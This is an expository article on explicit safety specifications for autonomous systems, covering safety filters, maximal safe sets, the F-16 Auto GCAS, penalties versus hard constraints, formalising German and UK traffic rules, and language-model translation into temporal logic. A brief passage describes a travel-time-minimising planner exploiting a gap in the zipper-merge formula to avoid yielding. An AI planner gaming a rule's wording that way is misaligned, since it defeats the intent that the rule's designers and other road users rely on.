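# The costs of writing safety requirements explicitly for autonomous systems: hard design, restricted actions and online computation

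## What an explicit safety specification is and how it is enforced

A safety specification is an explicit, machine-checkable statement of what an autonomous system must never do, and of the assumptions under which this must hold. "The car never touches another road user, as long as the road is dry and the brakes work" becomes a specification once someone writes it as inequalities that a computer can evaluate. Engineers write specifications for cars, drones, robot arms and aircraft. They usually enforce them with separate software that checks each action just before the machine carries it out, and replaces any action that breaks the rule. The proposed actions can come from a human pilot, a conventional controller or a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. If the specification is right and the software enforces it, the machine stays out of the forbidden situations whichever of these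 proposes the actions.

### States, actions and disturbances

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brings its competing versions together. The state is the set of variables that are enough to predict how the system and its surroundings will behave. For a car on an empty road, position and speed are enough; in traffic, the state also includes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. An action is what the system can set at each control cycle (one round of sensing, deciding and acting), such as braking force or steering angle. A disturbance is anything else that affects what happens next and that the system cannot choose, such as wind, a worn motor, another driver's next move or error in the engineer's model. The state x, action u and disturbance d together determine the next state, x′ = f(x, u, d).

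The main part of a specification is the failure set, the states the system must never enter, such as all those in which the vehicle touches an obstacle. The specification also includes assumptions about the range of disturbances the system has to withstand and about its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. According to Hsu and colleagues, a formal guarantee covers only a specified class of failures under stated conditions, so critics misread it when they object that it promises absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. That seems right, though it makes the conditions very important, since the car in the opening paragraph, for example, has no guarantee in the rain.

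### How a state can be unsafe before anything goes wrong

Suppose a vehicle drives at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) straight towards a wall. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and we ignore steering. The failure set contains every state in which the vehicle has reached the wall. At full braking, the vehicle needs v²/(2×6) metres to stop from speed v. From 12 m/s, it stops in 144/12 = 12 m after two seconds.

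If the vehicle is 10 m from the wall at that speed, it has hit nothing, so a check that only looks for contact finds no fault. But even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 4.9 m/s, and every other action makes the impact worse. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through the same kind of car-and-wall problem and call such states inevitable collision states. A filter that forbids only the failure set is therefore not enough, because by the time it intervenes, every available action may lead into that set.

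The engineer needs a safe set, which is a set of states outside the failure set where every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed range. Some safe set is nearly always easy to find. In a static environment, the states in which the robot stands still and touches nothing form one, since the robot can stay there by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. The maximal safe set is more useful, because it contains all the states from which the system can still avoid failure forever. For the vehicle, it consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/12, which is 3 m at 6 m/s, 12 m at 12 m/s and 48 m at 24 m/s. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that leaves the maximal safe set fails within finite time,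 so it cannot return without failing first.

### Permissible actions, permissiveness and conservatism

A filter acts on actions, so the requirement about states has to become a rule about actions. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2017), in *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots*, define a specification as such a rule, a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the system may take that action in that state and 0 if it may not. They require the function to allow at least one action in every state, to avoid deadlock. The actions it allows in a given state are that state's permissible action set.

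*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard criterion, under which an action is safe, and so gets a 1, if every next state it can produce lies in the maximal safe set. For the vehicle, suppose that each control cycle lasts 0.1 s and has constant acceleration. Holding 12 m/s for one cycle covers 1.2 m and leaves the stopping distance at 12 m, so it is safe only if the wall is at least 13.2 m away. One cycle of full acceleration raises the speed to 12.3 m/s and needs about 13.8 m in total. If the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and the wall is exactly 12 m away, full braking is the only safe action.

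Any correct specification must therefore forbid the vehicle from holding its speed at 13 m or accelerating fully at 13.5 m. These actions are physically unsafe, so no improvement in the design can make them available. A rule that requires full braking whenever the wall is nearer than 20 m also keeps a vehicle at 12 m/s from hitting the wall, but at 15 m it forbids holding speed and accelerating, which are both still safe for another cycle. Forbidding actions that are in fact safe is called conservatism. Its opposite, permissiveness, is the extent to which the enforced specification allows safe actions.

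Morse and colleagues order specifications by what they allow, calling one weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows, and possibly more. They tried 540 specifications on a simulated home-care robot, combining different limits on its speed, its battery margin and the time it could take to reach its user. For each, they computed the probability that the robot would attend to the person under the best possible controller. As expected, that probability rose as the specifications weakened, because a weaker specification leaves the controller every option it had before. But weakening is harmless only until the specification allows the whole maximal safe set, and anything it allows beyond that can lead to failure.

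Whether a restriction is necessary also depends on the assumptions. If the specification allows for brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 12 m/s becomes 18 m. A filter that restricts the system no more than those brakes require will seem conservative to anyone who knows that the real brakes deliver 6 m/s².

### The parts of a safety filter

A safety filter is software that checks each proposed action during operation and replaces any that is not permissible. It has three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is acceptable. A fallback policy is the behaviour that keeps the system safe, such as braking to a stop. An intervention rule determines what the system does when the monitor rejects an action.

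The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a well-documented example. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system took over and pulled it out of the dive. The monitor in Auto GCAS projects the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began now and compares it with the terrain, plus a buffer. The fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level, then pulls up at 5g. The intervention switches control to the fallback and returns it once the terrain is clear. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the JNS news report *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash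 system*.

The example of the vehicle and the wall shows why such a scheme can give a guarantee. Suppose the wall is 13.5 m away and the controller requests a constant 12 m/s. The monitor predicts that 12.3 m will remain after one cycle, checks that this is enough to brake (braking takes 12 m), and allows the action. In the next cycle the same request would leave only 11.1 m, so the monitor rejects it, the filter brakes, and the vehicle stops 0.3 m short of the wall. Every allowed action leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so if the fallback works at the start, it works at every later cycle. This holds for any controller, even one designed to hit the wall. Hsu and colleagues prove the general version and note that the filter only has to keep the fallback available and may never apply it.

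According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, the argument depends on fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails. Fresh estimates matter because at 12 m/s, a position reading that is one 0.1 s cycle old is wrong by 1.2 m, four times the 0.3 m gap left when the vehicle stops.

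Some filters intervene by switching fully to the fallback, but many make a gentler correction by computing the permissible action closest to the proposed one. They often use a control barrier function, which is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. The filter limits how fast this function can decrease. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes most existing filters of either type as binary: they pass acceptable actions unchanged and replace unacceptable ones.

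Hsu and colleagues call a safety filter perfect if it overrides an action only when that action would take the system directly out of the maximal safe set. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that, for robots that follow a fixed motion policy, the maximal safe set contains the safe set of every correct certificate. A filter built on the maximal set therefore never intervenes where a filter built on another correct certificate would let the robot continue. For most real robots nobody can compute the maximal set, so engineers settle for a smaller one.

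The size of the certified set depends largely on the fallback. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares three fallbacks for a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane: braking to a stop, and evasive acceleration to either side. Each fallback certifies only the states from which its own manoeuvre is safe, so replacing the stop with a swerve adds some states and removes others. The paper's method runs several fallbacks in parallel and accepts a state if any of them works, which makes it more permissive but requires more computation.

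An overly conservative filter can also fail to protect anyone, because its users may switch it off. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### Before deployment and during operation

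Engineers can do part of the filter's work offline, before deployment, and leave the rest for the computer to do online, within the control cycle. In the wall example, an engineer can derive the condition "distance at least v²/12" once, and the filter then evaluates one inequality per cycle. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the braking manoeuvre every cycle, predicting two seconds of motion in 20 steps of 0.1 s. The inequality is clearly the better choice here. With many more state variables, it is no longer available, because the computation needed to find the maximal safe set grows exponentially with their number, while simulating one manoeuvre usually remains feasible.

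Hobbs and colleagues describe how a filter can combine a safe set computed offline with simulation online. The larger the safe set, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. Simulation is easier to adapt to a changing environment because the filter needs only new parameters, not a new safe set, but simulated predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

These ideas come from separate fields. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from 1976 and owes much to Jean-Pierre Aubin, studies the states from which a system can keep meeting its constraints. The set of all such states, called the "viability kernel", is the maximal safe set. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published supervisory control theory, a method for automatically constructing a supervisor that blocks events so that a system keeps to its specification. Aviation contributed run-time assurance,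 which places a trusted monitor and backup around a controller that nobody can fully verify. Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014, and the standards body ASTM has since published a standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft.

### Hard requirements, penalties and limits on average cost

A failure set expresses a hard requirement that the system never enter it as long as the assumptions hold. Much work on "safe" machine learning aims at something weaker. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) describes three levels of safety. At the highest level, the system satisfies the constraint at all times. At the second, it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability, which may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but is much harder to defend for a car. At the lowest, the designer only encourages compliance through a penalty or a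 limit on expected total cost.

The limit on expected cost is common in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer assigns a cost to failure and requires the average cost to stay within a budget. Suppose each collision with the wall costs 1 and the budget is 0.001 per trip. A fleet that hits the wall ten times in 10,000 trips is within budget, whereas a hard requirement would rule out all ten collisions. Oh and colleagues object to the expected-cost formulation because it permits rare catastrophes on individual trips.

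A penalty instead subtracts points from the reward at each failure. Suppose braking late earns two extra points per trip and causes a collision on one trip in a thousand. With a penalty of 1,000 points, late braking gains two points per trip and loses one on average, so the learner does best by braking late and occasionally crashing. With a penalty above 2,000 points, it does best by braking early. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, proves that for systems without random disturbances, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes the optimal behaviour safe whenever safety is still possible. A penalty can therefore replace a hard requirement in principle. But designers often cannot compute how large it has to be, and choosing a very large one to be safe can make learning numerically difficult. The theorem also applies to the optimal behaviour, which a trained system only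 approximates.

The equivalence weakens further when a learning algorithm adds a bonus for keeping its choice of action random, as many do to help them explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly. Penalties can still approximate it as closely as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the learner's most probable action matches that of the constrained problem. An engineer cannot tell from the reward alone whether the penalty is above that threshold.

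*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft constraints for training in simulation, for preferences, and for recoverable lapses, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. It reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions, and suggests using penalties in training and a hard filter in operation. It adds that hard constraints need accurate models and a safety calculation that always has a solution, and that they make the system somewhat conservative.

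An explicit hard requirement has three drawbacks. First, designers must specify both the failure set and the assumptions correctly, because the filter enforces the requirement as written, even if it omits something. Second, enforcement restricts the actions the system can choose, and it rules out some safe actions whenever the safe set in use is smaller than the maximal one. Third, the check must finish within every control cycle, because the vehicle keeps moving during the computation.

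## Why a safety requirement is hard to write down

The requirement for the vehicle and the wall could be written as one inequality. Most requirements on a real car start as sentences, many of them in a traffic code that legislators wrote for human drivers and judges. To enforce these requirements in software, engineers have to restate them as conditions on positions, speeds and distances, and settle questions that the legislators left open.

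### One rule, from statute to formula

The German road traffic code (StVO) says that when a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let vehicles from the ending lane move over "immediately before the road narrows", one after each vehicle in the continuing lane. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated this "zipper merge" and five other rules for dual carriageways into logic. They split each rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do), and put any exceptions in the premise. They then break both parts into predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "this car is changing lanes". The approach follows Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, who first fix the logical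 form of a rule with its vague terms as placeholders, then define each placeholder in measurable terms.

A zipper merge is a sequence of events, so the formula needs operators for time as well as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a 2023 survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives a simple example: always, if a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the pavement.

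For the zipper merge, call the car whose behaviour we are checking A. It drives in the continuing lane behind car B, and car C is in the ending lane. In words, the formula is roughly this:

> At all times, if A is to the left of C, near it and not in front of it, C's lane is about to end, and B stays directly ahead of A up to the merging point, then from that time on, whenever A and B are both past the merging point, B is not directly ahead of A.

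If B is no longer directly ahead of A, C has presumably moved between them. Each phrase of the statute needed a measurable substitute, and most substitutes required a number.

| Words in the StVO | What the formula checks | What the engineer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| "a lane comes to an end" | C has less than a set length of lane left | 55 m at a German site, 20 m at a Chinese one |
| "the adjacent lane" | A is to the left of C, near it and not in front of it | "Near" means within 5 m |
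| "immediately before the road narrows" | Whether each car has passed a fixed point beyond which nobody can merge | Where that point lies |
| "in turn after each vehicle" | B is not directly ahead of A after the merge | Nothing further |

Esterle and colleagues chose 55 m for the German site because the lane there starts to narrow much earlier. For a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the rule covers the last 3.7 seconds of the lane at the German site and the last 1.3 seconds at the other.

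### Cases nobody listed

The formula departs from the statute in at least three situations. The first is when the left lane ends. The statute covers a lane that ends on either side, but the formula's premise requires A to be to the left of C, which is never true when the left lane ends. In logic, an if-then statement with a false premise counts as true, so every driver there satisfies the formula, even one who lets nobody in.

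Suppose A drops back to leave a gap, but C hesitates and stays in its lane. A and B pass the merging point with B still directly ahead of A, so A violates the formula. The statute only requires A to let C in, but A can satisfy the formula only if C actually merges, which A cannot control. Finally, suppose C merges properly and a little later moves to another lane. B is then directly ahead of A again, and A violates the formula because its conclusion has to keep holding.

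All three are easy to repair once someone has thought of them, but thinking of every relevant case is hard because the list has no obvious end. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. A driver may not cross it to identify an offender whose offence did no harm. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over it if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Another rule allows crossing "only in exceptional cases", which leaves the list of cases open.

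An engineer can also make mistakes when writing down the exceptions they do list. The StVO bans overtaking on the right, except in dense traffic, in certain special lanes, and in built-up areas that are not on a motorway. The ban applies only when no exception holds, so a formula for it joins the negated exceptions with "and". The last one becomes "not in a built-up area, or on a motorway", which needs brackets. Because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", omitting the brackets makes the ban apply everywhere on motorways, and drivers lose the exception for dense traffic where they most need it.

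Encoding the whole traffic code is arduous, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), so researchers usually begin with a small part of it, mostly the rules for motorways or basic junctions. Motorways are probably easier than junctions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, who formalised rules for intersections, note that following too closely caused only 16.1% of accidents and inappropriate speed only 10.8%. They consider both fairly simple to prevent, since a car only has to keep its distance or slow down, while at an intersection it has to follow many rules.

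### Vague words and the numbers that replace them

Some words in the German traffic code (StVO) have no settled meaning until a court defines them. The code restricts overtaking, for example, without saying what counts as overtaking. Earlier formalisations counted a manoeuvre as overtaking only if the car changed lanes, passed and returned, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 1968 that passing is enough. Esterle and colleagues follow the court, so under their definition a driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes slower traffic in the lane to the left breaks a rule that would not have applied under the earlier definition.

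British rules have the same problem. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the part of the UK Highway Code that deals with junctions. Rule 171 tells drivers to stop at the line and wait for a "safe gap", and other rules ask them to "take extra care" or look around. People know roughly what to do with such phrases, but a program needs precise definitions. Sartor and colleagues also expect to have to add common-sense rules that are not in the Code.

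A traffic rule can be clear in meaning without giving the number that a formal version needs. Under the StVO, a driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used it for cars as well because they had no other figure. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, chose a maximum difference of 20 km/h for the "slightly higher" speed at which drivers may pass a queue on the right. A difference of 15 km/h is therefore substantial in one formalisation and slight in the other. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the two provisions concern different manoeuvres, but neither number follows from the law.

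"Dense traffic" is even harder to define, because there is no official density value for automated vehicles to use. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense if a car has at least eight others within 20 m. On a two-lane carriageway, that means nine vehicles in about 80 m of lane, or one every 9 m, which is close to a standstill. With three lanes, one vehicle every 13 m is enough. The exception can therefore apply on a three-lane carriageway but not on a two-lane one with the same spacing, which the legislators surely did not intend.

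Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate nine motorway rules and list 24 parameters that the user has to set. These include how hard a car may brake before the braking is "abrupt" (2 m/s²) and how long a driver has to restore a safe distance after someone cuts in (3 s). To keep such choices open to scrutiny, they first write each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers can check, and then translate that version into logic.

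Vagueness is also useful in law. Zin and colleagues note that legislators use open terms deliberately, so that a rule can adapt to circumstances. Maierhofer and colleagues add that courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, and argue that automated vehicles, which record their surroundings, can and should follow precise rules. This is a good argument for setting a numerical threshold, but it does not help engineers choose the right one. A fixed threshold also stays the same on an empty road at noon and on a crowded one in fog, unless the engineer adds conditions for each.

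### Predicates the car cannot reliably evaluate

A car can use a formula during operation only if it can work out whether the formula's predicates are true. The simplest of the six rules, for a safe lane change, requires a car crossing a lane boundary to have a safe distance to the car behind it in the new lane. Whether the distance is safe depends on that car's speed, its driver's reaction time and the strength of its brakes. Sensors can measure the speed, with some error, but the other two are assumptions. If the car behind is travelling at 31.5 m/s but the sensors read 30 m/s, its stopping distance is about 7 m longer than the one calculated from the sensor reading, assuming that its driver reacts in one second and it can brake at 8 m/s².

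Formalisations often do not address this problem. Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct. Esterle and colleagues evaluated their predicates on recorded traffic data that already contained the track of every vehicle, but on the road a lorry may block a car's view of half the vehicles around it.

Recognition errors are worse than measurement errors because they can stop a rule from applying. Manas and colleagues note that small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The software then treats the premise "there is a stop sign ahead" as false, so the car satisfies its formula even though it drives through the junction without stopping.

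### Rules that conflict, and rulebooks

On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but the zipper rule requires it to let others in. Esterle and colleagues call the two rules contradictory because the German road traffic regulations (StVO) do not list the zipper merge as an exception to right of way. Courts decide each case individually and often divide the blame after a collision, but software has to decide beforehand. Esterle and colleagues avoid the contradiction in their formal rule set only by leaving right of way to future work.

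If an engineer joins conflicting rules with "and", some states will have no permissible action. Morse and colleagues rule out this deadlock in their definition of a specification. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes one remedy, a rulebook, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the designer ranks the rules by priority. When the car cannot satisfy them all, it violates the less important rule.

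Suppose a parked van half blocks the lane and a pedestrian is standing next to it. The car can stay in its lane and pass 0.5 m from the pedestrian, cross the solid centre line by a metre and pass at 1.5 m, or wait. The rulebook has three rules, in order of priority: keep 1.5 m from pedestrians, do not cross a solid line, do not obstruct traffic. Waiting breaks only the lowest rule, so the car waits, possibly until the van leaves. If the designer swaps the lower two rules, the car crosses the line instead. The pedestrian rule clearly belongs first, but the car's behaviour here depends on the order of the other two, to which the designer may have given little thought.

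The designer therefore has to specify the ranking too, which takes more work. Nine rules form 36 pairs. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides five Chinese traffic documents into 310 provisions, which form 47,895 pairs. Most of these pairs never conflict, and sorting the provisions takes far fewer comparisons, but someone has to find the pairs that do. Censi and colleagues ease the task by requiring only a partial ranking. Manas and colleagues describe a later variant in which the designer assigns rules to classes and ranks only the classes. With either method, the designer needs another way to choose between outcomes that the ranking does not order.

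A strict ranking also makes even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweigh any violation of a lower one. The car in the example would therefore cross the line by any distance to gain the last centimetre of the 1.5 m. A tolerance solves this but adds another threshold. It is also unclear who should decide the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues want rulebooks to reflect law, ethics and local culture, and Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow ranked rules.

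### Whether violations indict the drivers or the formula

Formulas can be tested on recordings of human driving. Esterle and colleagues used public recordings from two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China, and checked the vehicles against the formulas at every time step, assuming a reaction time of one second. Drivers were closer than the safe distance to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% of the time in the Chinese ones. About one lane change in four at both sites left too little distance to the car behind. About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese site broke the zipper formula.

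Some of these violations come from how the formula defines a safe distance. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study did, which they attribute to including reaction time in the calculation. For two cars at 20 m/s with equal brakes, a reaction time of one second requires a gap of 20 m, and one of 0.3 seconds requires 6 m. Their distance rule also applies at all times, so if another car squeezes in ahead of a careful driver, that driver is in violation until the gap opens again.

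The figure for lane changes is the most doubtful. The formula requires the full distance at the moment the car crosses the line, as if the car might then brake as hard as it can and the driver behind had not seen it coming. In a busy merge, the driver behind has usually been watching and often begun to slow down. If one lane change in four were dangerous in the ordinary sense, crashes at merges would be far more common. The lack of crashes doesn't show that the gaps are safe, since a gap too short for an emergency stop does no harm until there is an emergency. But the figure measures how often drivers rely on each other's cooperation more than how often they are reckless.

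Other evidence suggests that the drivers are at fault. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways, assuming a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds. Under their settings, two cars at 108 km/h need a gap of just 11 m, yet only 62.92% of vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, and only 36.56% obeyed all the rules tested. These are shares of vehicles, so one brief lapse counts as much as tailgating for the whole recording, and they aren't comparable with the 8% of driving time. Only 77.92% kept to the speed limits, which are among the least ambiguous traffic rules.

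Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and U-turns, and forming an emergency lane, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or needed to form one. This shows that the formulas do not raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it does not show that they would detect a violation. Esterle and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also counting violations as a share of the time in which a rule's premise is true. They suggest that a rate near 100% would probably mean an error in the formula, and say that the recordings helped them find errors in their predicates.

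We can't reach such a verdict from a rate of 25%. An engineer could look at the lane changes one by one, or check whether the short gaps more often lead to hard braking. Without that, a car that enforces the formula could not make a manoeuvre that people make every day, and would have to wait for a larger gap. Maierhofer and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that automated vehicles react faster than people, so they can obey the rules strictly and still keep up with the traffic.

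Written rules at least make it possible to count violations. Jian and colleagues ran a rule monitor at a national competition in China, where 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. They found that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. They suspect that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects, without representing legal priority.

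### From one rule to everything people want

Traffic rules are fairly easy to turn into a safety requirement because legislators have already done part of the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the general problem. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. They rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

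| Level | Form of the specification | Possible example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A car that only imitates recorded drivers |
| 1 | A pool of people judge the system by intuition | Test passengers rate its trips |
| 2 | Natural language, which an opaque AI system interprets | "Drive considerately near schools" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The safe-distance rule |
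| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | The same rule, with a learned detector deciding what counts as a vehicle |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people check, combined into a whole | AI drafts a formula for each provision, and lawyers and engineers review it |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, at great effort | The whole traffic code, with all its exceptions |
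| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | None exists |

The formulas in this section belong at level 3, or at level 4 once a camera and a neural network supply the predicates. Dalrymple and colleagues regard writing specifications as routine in conventional control, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a safe region, but concede that it becomes harder as systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

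Engineers can substitute something measurable for a concept they cannot define, but optimisation tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the measure without satisfying the concept. Under the German zipper formula, a planner that minimises travel time could accelerate A past C while C still has 56 m of lane left. When C reaches the 55 m mark, A is already in front, so the formula's premise is false and A need not let C in. A human driver might do the same out of impatience, but the planner would do it whenever it reduced travel time.

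Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that a proof that a system satisfies its specification is worth little if nobody can write the specification correctly. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by generating cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Finally, they argue that safety can be easier to define for the whole system than for its parts. For example, an engineer can state that a car must not hit anyone without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

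The first reply is fair as a comparison, but it does not make the specification easier to write. The second seems stronger, because a program that compared the zipper formula with a rival version would soon produce an example in which the lane ends on the left. As for the third, a system-level definition helps most in design and testing, but on the road a filter still has to act on whatever the detector reports.

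Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues are much more confident about traffic rules. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, they claim that compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. This may well be right when a formula captures the rule and the car can evaluate it. But the claim is only about enforcement, and a car that followed the zipper formula perfectly would still fail drivers whose lane ends on the left.

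### Translation by language models

Few people are experts in both logic and traffic law, so researchers have tried to automate the translation of rules into logic. Large language models are now the most common tool and outperform earlier neural translators, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). TR2MTL, an early system for traffic rules, used GPT-4 and translated rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic with 72.91% accuracy, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

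Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty court rules on the solid white line into the logic programming language Prolog. When it translated them directly, with nineteen worked examples, it got 12 right (60%). Their own method has the model first identify who must do what and under which conditions, then describe the traffic scene, and only then write the logic. With this method, it got 15 right (75%).

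The remaining errors are familiar ones, in which the model translated the words but left decisions to the engineer. It would write a predicate for "safe distance" without giving a number. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no reference to time, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It also failed to state consistently which rule takes priority when two conflict.

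Newer models do better on software requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. These models all have successors, so the figures are more likely too low than too high for current models. But if each formula independently has an 83% chance of being correct, a set of nine has only a 19% chance of being entirely correct.

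The models did worst on one short requirement, which allows a manual override except under two conditions. On average they got it right 17% of the time. A typical answer amounted to "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". A system could satisfy that formula and still permit the override when one of the conditions holds. Traffic codes contain many exceptions of this form. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a related error, in which a model treated "unless" as "not" when it meant "until this happens". The models in that study were good at identifying the predicates but weaker at combining them correctly.

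Connecting a formula to the right predicates is a separate problem. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that models translate very well when placeholders stand in for the predicates, but do much worse at matching the placeholders to things in a real scene. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where formulas had to use a given vocabulary, the older GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula only 8.3% of the time, and 14.7% when given examples. Mostly it used the wrong names or invented predicates, which would leave a car with nothing to measure.

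Software tools and human help both raise accuracy. *LTLGuard* (2026) used tools that enforce the grammar of the logic and supply relevant examples, which raised the accuracy of Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model, from 31.4% to 67.1%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 system that was right 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.11% of the time when a person could resolve ambiguities. Jian and colleagues improved a different step, finding which provisions apply in a given situation. They matched each law to a catalogue of 227 road and traffic features before asking Qwen3-8B, a small model, what the driver must and must not do. The model's answers scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 unaided, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with hand-written answers. However, the answers are sentences, so someone still has to choose the predicates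 and thresholds.

Generating several candidates is easy, and for four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested, at least one of five attempts was correct for 93% of the requirements. But someone has to pick out the correct one, and the faulty override formula looks sensible to anyone who can't read temporal logic.

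## How enforcement shrinks the permissible action set

An engineer who has written the requirement correctly still has to enforce it. The vehicle from the first section is driving towards a wall 24 m away at 12 m/s. It can brake at up to 6 m/s², so it needs 12 m to stop, and it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Any braking or acceleration within these limits is safe for the next control cycle of 0.1 s. Even after a cycle of full acceleration, the vehicle would be 22.8 m from the wall at 12.3 m/s and could stop in 12.6 m. A filter that forbids any of these actions is therefore conservative, provided the engineer's braking figures are right.

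In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) build filters from a set of allowed actions and a rule for moving a proposed action into that set. The allowed set must lie within the largest set of actions that keeps the system safe from its current state. Most filters allow much less than this largest set, and engineers can do more about some of the reasons than others.

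### Safe sets smaller than the maximal one

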